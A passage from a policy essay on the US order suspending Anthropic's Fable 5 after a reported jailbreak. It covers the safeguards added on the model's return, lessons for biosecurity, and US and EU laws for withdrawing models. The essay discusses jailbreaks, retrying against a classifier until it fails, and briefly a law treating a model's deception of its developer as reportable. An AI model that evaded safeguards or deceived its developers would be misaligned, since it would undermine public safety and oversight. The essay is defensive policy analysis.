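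The best argument for the order is that officials had to decide before anyone could test the jailbreak properly. The warning came from a company that stood to lose money if Anthropic did badly, and it concerned a model with abilities that Anthropic had called dangerous. The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that Lutnick's letter referred to a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries would use the models. If the jailbreak had proved universal, each extra day the model stayed online could have led to serious damage.

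Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the jailbreak was narrow and that the flaws found with it were minor and already known. It said that the US government, AISI and others had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak, and that the government had given only verbal evidence. Anthropic argued that every developer's safeguards have narrow jailbreaks, so withdrawing models because of them would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a transparent process set out in law.

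The two sides also disagree about the release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved it. Officials complained that Anthropic had released the model before the government set up a clearinghouse under an executive order of 2 June, according to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*.

Outsiders criticised both the government and Anthropic. Dozens of security executives and experts argued in the open letter that several other models could find such flaws and that the order had taken the best tools away from defenders. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, denied that there had been a jailbreak but thought Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down when the government asked. The Decoder doubted that anyone could meet a demand for unhackable models, but noted that Anthropic's chief executive,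 Dario Amodei, had said in 2023 that a jailbreak "could be life or death".

The government's argument justifies a pause of a few days better than one of almost three weeks. Once testers could run the same flaws through other models, officials no longer had to act on a suspicion. Anthropic could also have offered to send all software work to Opus 4.8 during the tests, leaving Fable 5 available for everything else.

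The jailbreak may not have been the only motive for the order. The National Security Agency had wanted emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite, and officials were unhappy about which foreign organisations had received Mythos. The administration was also fighting Anthropic in court over the military's use of its models. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable hacking abilities. This doesn't prove that the order was a punishment, but the same official finding would have been more convincing from a tester with no part in those disputes.

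### The terms of return

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases and sends the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. In the remaining cases, the company says, the model may give information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. That claim matters because an attacker can keep retrying until the classifier misses a request. The 99% figure covers only the reported technique and doesn't measure how well the classifier handles new ones.

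The new filter flags more harmless programming and debugging requests than the first version did, and Anthropic has not said how many more. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* points out that users had already complained about the first version's strictness.

CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that account is accurate, it is awkward for the government, because it implies that the safeguards were already strong when the order arrived.

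Anthropic also made several commitments:

- Government testers get early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
- Anthropic notifies the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and shares the new safeguards it builds in response.
- The government sees Anthropic's threat intelligence reports before publication.
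- Anthropic provides staff and computing power for joint research.
- A new team watches the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

Anthropic began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on the severity scale for jailbreaks that it published in July. In his letter lifting the controls, Lutnick recorded Anthropic's promise to "inform the US government of any malicious activity", as quoted in Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. He also reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, which cites Reuters.

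### What carries over to biology

The case is good evidence that a government can get a model withdrawn within about a day of hearing about a jailbreak, which is easily fast enough for a biological project that takes months. The case also shows why a developer should set up identity checks and topic restrictions before an emergency. The order applied to foreigners and the concern was hacking, but Anthropic had to withdraw the whole model for everyone. In the decision example with invented numbers, suspending the model lost ten times as much benefit as sending only biology questions to a weaker model.

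Anthropic's strongest argument would be much harder to make in biology. Anthropic could give other models the same code and check whether they found the same flaws. Testing whether another model helps a novice just as much with a biological project requires specialists to grade long answers, and a laboratory trial may still give a different result. A government facing a universal biological jailbreak would therefore have to restrict the model's help with biology before it knew how much the jailbreak adds, and should make the restriction expire unless later tests support it.

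The argument about defenders applies only partly to biology. In computer security, attackers and defenders look for the same flaws, and a defender with a better model can sometimes fix one the same day. Vaccines take much longer to develop, so losing a model's help with biology for a week would usually delay defensive work less. An outbreak would be an exception, as the complaints from the Centers for Disease Control suggest.

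An order that covers only foreigners is also poorly suited to preventing terrorism. The suspects in the Las Vegas and Palm Springs attacks were Americans. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, it could have obeyed the order and still left Fable 5 available to any American planning an attack.

### The laws compared

Governments in the United States and the European Union have several legal tools relevant to a jailbroken model, but only two of those tools allow them to take it off the market.

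| Law | What triggers it | How fast it works | Would a jailbreak alone count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | A risk to national security, such as use by foreign military intelligence | The same day | It did in June 2026, but no court ruled on it |
| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | A planned release of a frontier model | Before release, if the company takes part | No, and the scheme is voluntary |
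| EU AI Act, power to withdraw | Usually an evaluation that finds a serious risk | No deadline, probably weeks or months | A universal one might, a narrow one probably not |
| EU AI Act, incident reports | Death, serious harm or a comparable event | "Without undue delay" | No |
| California's SB 53 | Mostly incidents that have caused harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No |
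| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Much the same as in California | 72 hours | Probably not |

### Export controls and the June executive order

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence. Rozenshtein explains that these letters take effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule normally requires. The department had used them to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the June order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

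Lawyers doubt that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that export rules don't cover remote use of cloud software. Congress was also considering a bill to extend the rules to remote access, which would probably be unnecessary if they already covered it.

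Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a user sees only the model's answers, never its weights or source code. The department could reply that someone can train a copy of a model on enough of its answers, but according to the essay, existing rules offer little support for treating that possibility as an export. The essay also notes that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries but restricted foreigners from all countries.

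Rozenshtein considers the legal basis plausible. Under one theory he raises, a dangerous answer could itself be controlled technology if it contains information someone needs to develop a controlled item. This would suit biology better than a ban on the whole model, because it targets the dangerous answers. But the June letter named the models and did not mention particular answers. Commerce can also send the same kind of letter under section 744.4 of the export rules, which covers chemical and biological weapons. A letter under that section would avoid the strained reference to military intelligence, but it would still face the question of whether remote use is an export.

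No judge has settled these questions. A legal technology company with employees in Canada sued over the order but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Commerce could therefore send another such letter at any time, and the developer would have to obey it or risk criminal penalties while it waited for a court to rule.

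The executive order of 2 June set up voluntary cooperation between developers and the government on the release of frontier models, but it includes no power to recall one. Still, a company may find an informal request hard to refuse. In late June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI said at the time that such a process should not become "the long-term default" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

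### The European Union's power to withdraw a model

Article 93 of the EU AI Act explicitly allows the European Commission to ask the provider of a general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks, to restrict, withdraw or recall it. US law has no equivalent explicit power. The Commission can also ask for better safeguards if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk from the most capable models. These are formally requests, but a provider that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026, a month after Fable 5 returned.

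The EU procedure is slower than a letter from the US government. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission's AI Office to a concrete risk. The office can then demand documents and evaluate the model, and may hold talks with the provider before the Commission requests any action. The AI Act sets no overall deadline for this process. A cooperative provider could fix a jailbreak long before it ends, so the Commission's power matters most when a provider refuses to act or has no fix.

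The Act doesn't mention jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak that gives the public a frontier model's full help with biological weapons would be strong evidence of a systemic risk. A narrow one like Amazon's would probably not be enough, especially if other models gave the same answers. The Commission would therefore have to consider much the same factors as those in Anthropic's severity scale, but it would have a right to see the evidence.

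The Act also requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. The EU's code of practice, which Anthropic and OpenAI have signed, sets deadlines of two to 15 days depending on the harm. A jailbreak that has caused no such harm is not a serious incident, but the code also requires a company to update its risk report to the AI Office if it has reason to think its argument for accepting the risk no longer holds. A universal biological jailbreak that was hard to fix would surely meet that test.

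### Reporting laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law lists four kinds: harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, death or injury after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk. Only the last can occur before anyone is hurt, and it concerns the model's behaviour rather than a user's. A developer that discovered a universal biological jailbreak would therefore not have to report it under this part of the law.

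The law addresses jailbreaks indirectly, by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a company promised in its framework to repair or restrict a model within three days and then did nothing, the state could seek a penalty, but it would have much less to enforce if the framework were vague.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have created a broader reporting duty. It also covered a "critical failure" of a developer's controls, if the failure provided evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A universal jailbreak could plausibly have qualified. The amended law follows California's definitions closely but gives developers only 72 hours to report.

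For biological attacks, these laws mostly require reports too late, because the first reportable event could be the epidemic itself. A better rule would require developers to report any confirmed universal jailbreak in biology confidentially within a few days, whether or not anyone had misused it. Anthropic's promise to tell the US government about significant jailbreaks comes close to this, but it applies to only one company.

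### Copies no government can recall

All these powers work through the developer. Anthropic could obey the June order because Fable 5 ran on computers that it or its partners controlled. If Anthropic had published the model's weights, deleting its own copy would not have removed the copies other people had downloaded.

R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* explains that officials enforce export controls on physical goods by tracking serial numbers and inspecting the places where buyers keep them. A hosted model has no serial number or buyer's site to inspect, but its developer can close accounts. That doesn't work for a downloaded model, which its owner can copy to another computer without telling anyone. American export rules also generally exempt software that is already widely available to the public, so the models that are hardest to control in practice are often outside the rules as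 well.

An EU recall would also not affect anyone who already had a private copy of an open-weight model and a suitable computer. The Commission could get the developer to stop offering the model and perhaps persuade websites to remove it. That would inconvenience a novice who had not yet downloaded it, and a novice who relied on a hosting company might lose access altogether. Reporting laws would help even less, because the developer may never learn of an incident.

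A government that wants to control an open-weight model therefore has to act before its release, which may not be possible if the model comes from another country. The order that suspended Fable 5 did not apply to Kimi K2.7, although Anthropic's tests showed that it could find the same flaws.
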